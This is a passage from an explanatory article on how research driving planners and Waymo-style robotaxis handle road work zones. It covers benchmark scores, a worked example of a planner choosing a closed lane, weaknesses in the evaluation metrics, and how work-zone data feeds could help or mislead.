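The researchers compared two versions of the planner with two existing driving systems on 76 work-zone layouts, each in three kinds of weather, for a total of 228 routes. The driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The better version of the planner, which uses a camera and lidar, scored 64.5, while SimLingo, the better of the existing systems, scored 60.5. On the 211 routes that all four systems had completed at an earlier stage, this version had 47 collisions and SimLingo had 71. But SimLingo finished more of the 228 routes without fault, 87 compared with 76.

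The lead in driving score is weak evidence that the new planner is better. Sahu and colleagues calculate that chance alone could produce a difference this large about one time in five, because the three runs of a layout are not independent. The rivals had not been trained on these work zones, and the new planner had an extra lidar that controlled its speed. None of the results is impressive in absolute terms, since even SimLingo failed to complete 62% of the routes without fault.

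The planner did badly in simulated towns it had not been trained on. Its score for detecting work-zone edges, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections, fell from 0.72 to about 0.17. Low confidence was part of the cause. In one unfamiliar town, lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an edge from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the score from 0.08 to 0.36. The software drew the same curves in both cases, so the higher threshold had discarded many correct edges.

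A developer can't just keep the lower threshold, because in a familiar town the software might then detect many false edges on the road. The episode shows how a car could enter a work zone that its software had partly recognized, and why a threshold that works in one city may be wrong in another.

### One scene: straight paint, slanting cones

Suppose a robotaxi is in the right of two lanes separated by a straight dashed line. A row of cones begins at the right kerb and slants across to the dashed line about 50 m away, closing the right lane for a repair. There is no other traffic. The car has to move left to follow the cones, although its painted lane continues straight ahead.

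The table shows the form each system's output would take. The entries are hypothetical because nobody has run all of the systems on this scene.

| System | A correct answer | A plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROADWork detector | Outlines of six cones and a van | The farthest cones are missing |
| ROADWork path network | Likely endpoints in the left lane | An endpoint straight ahead, behind the cones |
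| WorkDrive | "Steer left", a reason that names the cones, and a path bending left | "Go straight" and a matching straight path |
| REACT-Drive | A straight path corrected to bend left | The straight path, because no stored failure matches |
| SAGE | "Lane closed, hazard right, shift left" and a path bending left | The same reading with a path that goes straight |
| WZPlanner | One curve for the paint, one for the cones and a path into the left lane | The row of cones labelled as a lane line |

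The wrong answer for SAGE can follow from its published settings. Call the straight path A and the path that bends left B. Suppose the geometric ranking puts A first and B 20th, because A smoothly continues the car's motion. The language model reads the cones correctly, so in its order B is first and A is 40th. SAGE converts each rank to a number between 0 for first and 1 for last, then adds them with their weights:

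A: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (39 ÷ 119) = 0.098

B: 0.7 × (19 ÷ 119) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.112

SAGE chooses the option with the lower score, so it picks A and heads for the closed lane even though it interpreted the scene correctly. If the geometric ranking had put B tenth, B's score would have been 0.053 and SAGE would have moved left.

The final check would probably detect that A crosses the row of cones. (It wouldn't flag A for ending on the hazard side, because it measures sides from the car's current heading and A ends straight ahead.) But the check can replace a path only with one that differs from it by at most 38.4 pixels on average. At 50 m, a lane 3.3 m wide spans about 136 pixels in these images, so two paths that are a full lane apart over the last third of their length differ by about 45 pixels on average, which is too much for the check to replace one with the other.

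SAGE keeps A and records the conflict as unresolved unless another candidate lies closer to A and still clears the cones. This limit is meant to prevent a mistaken reading from sending the car across the road. It also means that the check can correct a path that clips a cone but not one that takes the wrong lane.

### What the scores leave out

A robotaxi that finds an unresolved conflict should slow down, stop or ask for help. WorkDrive and SAGE can't do any of these because they always output a path. Liu and colleagues require SAGE to output one even when its language model fails. The tests on recorded images therefore can't measure how often such software would stall, or give it credit for recognizing that a road is closed and the car should turn round.

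The recorded path has another drawback as a standard. Liu and colleagues explain that the five points SAGE receives as a starting hint come from the drive *after* the picture. The hint can therefore reveal the beginning of the answer, which a robotaxi would not have. If the human driver in the scene above began to move left within that first stretch, the hint would point left too.

Most work zones require little steering, so average scores also hide the difficult cases. Continuing at constant speed and heading broke a hard safety rule in only 6.6% of the scenes. In the 470 scenes where the driver's path ended well to one side, SAGE's geometric ranking alone was off by 37 pixels on average, more than five times its error in the other scenes. The language model reduced that error by about 4 pixels.

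The tests for collisions are crude as well. Liu and colleagues excluded 220 of their 2,306 scenes from the safety measures because the human driver's path failed at least one of them. Most of those drivers presumably passed close to a cone or barrier without hitting it. Some of the 7% of WorkDrive's paths that were counted as hitting an obstacle may be equally harmless. Its results include no figure for the human drivers.

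Nearly all ROADWork images show daylight and good weather, but more than half of fatal US work-zone crashes in 2024 happened at night, according to figures Liu and colleagues cite. The seven Waymos in the Bay Area also drove into closed lanes at night.

Only the CARLA test lets one mistake build on another, as happened in Chandler. If a simulated car gets stuck, it doesn't finish the route and its score falls. But the overall score combines stalls with collisions and wrong turns, so readers can't tell from it whether a cautious planner replaced one kind of failure with another.

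None of these studies tested Waymo's software. Waymo's cars have more sensors, a prebuilt map and remote assistance, and the company's figure of 10,000 work zones a day suggests the cars do much better than these research systems. The studies are still useful evidence of why the task is hard, because their systems sometimes detect and describe the cones correctly but choose the wrong path.

### Telling the car in advance

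Advance notice of a closure would spare a car some of this work. Waymo's recall remedy includes better ways to identify planned freeway work zones in advance. The US has a common format for such information, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), and the US Department of Transportation published version 4.2 in 2023.

A WZDx feed describes a work zone lane by lane, with values such as "closed", "shift-left" and "merge-right". In the scene above, it could list the right lane as closed on that block. A robotaxi could then move into the left lane before it detected the first cone, or choose another street. Without a common format, a company operating in a dozen cities would have to interpret each agency's records separately.

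Advance data would also help with timing, a weakness of onboard detection. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that reports whether a car is approaching, inside or leaving a work zone. On 490 ROADWork videos, the system detected 96.5% of the stretches inside a work zone, but nearly a third of the stretches it reported were false. It placed only 43% of the transitions, such as entering or leaving, within 30 frames of the right moment.

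The same system has to read temporary speed limits from signs because digital maps often lack them. In 35 minutes of driving, it found about 54% of the limits, though it never misread a number. It deliberately assumes no limit when it detects no sign. A data feed could supply both the start of the zone and the speed limit.

The feed identifies which lane the car must leave, but the car has to find the first cone, the shape of the lane shift and the workers by itself. Liu and colleagues therefore propose using the feed as additional evidence or training material for the vision-language model, not as a replacement for the sensors.

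### When the feed is wrong

If a crew finishes early, a feed can still list the closure, causing the car to take a detour or change lanes needlessly. If a crew starts early or never reports the job, the feed omits the closure, which is more dangerous because the car has no warning of the cones. Both errors can occur together when a job moves along the street, with the feed listing the old position as closed and the new one as open.

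Closures missing from a feed can make a car that uses the feed perform worse than a car without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lane is closed on one trip in 1,000. The car then detects a few cones, a pattern 500 times as likely in front of a closed lane as an open one. The odds of a closure rise from 1:999 to about 1:2, a probability of 33%. This is above the 9% threshold for stopping in the earlier quiet-street example, so the car stops.

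If the car also has a feed that lists 90% of closures, and the feed lists none here, the chance of a closure drops to about 1 in 10,000 before the car detects any cones. The same cones then raise it to only 5%, which is below the threshold, so the car drives into the closed lane.

The calculation is correct if the feed lists 90% of closures like this one. It is wrong if the missing 10% are mostly short utility jobs and the car has encountered one. If the feed lists only one in ten short utility jobs, the absence of a listing provides almost no evidence against a closure, and the probability stays at about 31%. Developers therefore need to know how complete a feed is for each type of work, and should give the absence of a listing little weight for types that often go unreported.

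Liu and colleagues suggest that a disagreement between the feed and a car's sensors could indicate that the layout has changed since the feed was published. A Waymo that detects cones where the feed lists none could slow down, ask remote assistance and report the location so that the next car has the information. If Cruise's cars had done this in May 2023, the one that a flagger turned away near Ocean Avenue might not have come back twice.

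Short-range radios could also help vehicles locate cones. Liu and colleagues mention research that attaches these radios to cones and reconstructs the layout from their distances to the vehicle. This would detect a cone that the wind had moved, but only at sites where the crew used cones with radios. The federal manual on signs and markings recommends a simpler measure to help automated vehicles, which is to use more reflective material or closer spacing. Reducing the spacing from 50 to 25 feet on a 25 mph street would give the vehicle's perception system twice as many cones from which to infer a line.

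A feed or a radio unit would not help with cones that no road crew put out and no agency lists, such as the ones the man in Denver had in his trunk or a cone placed on a robotaxi's hood.
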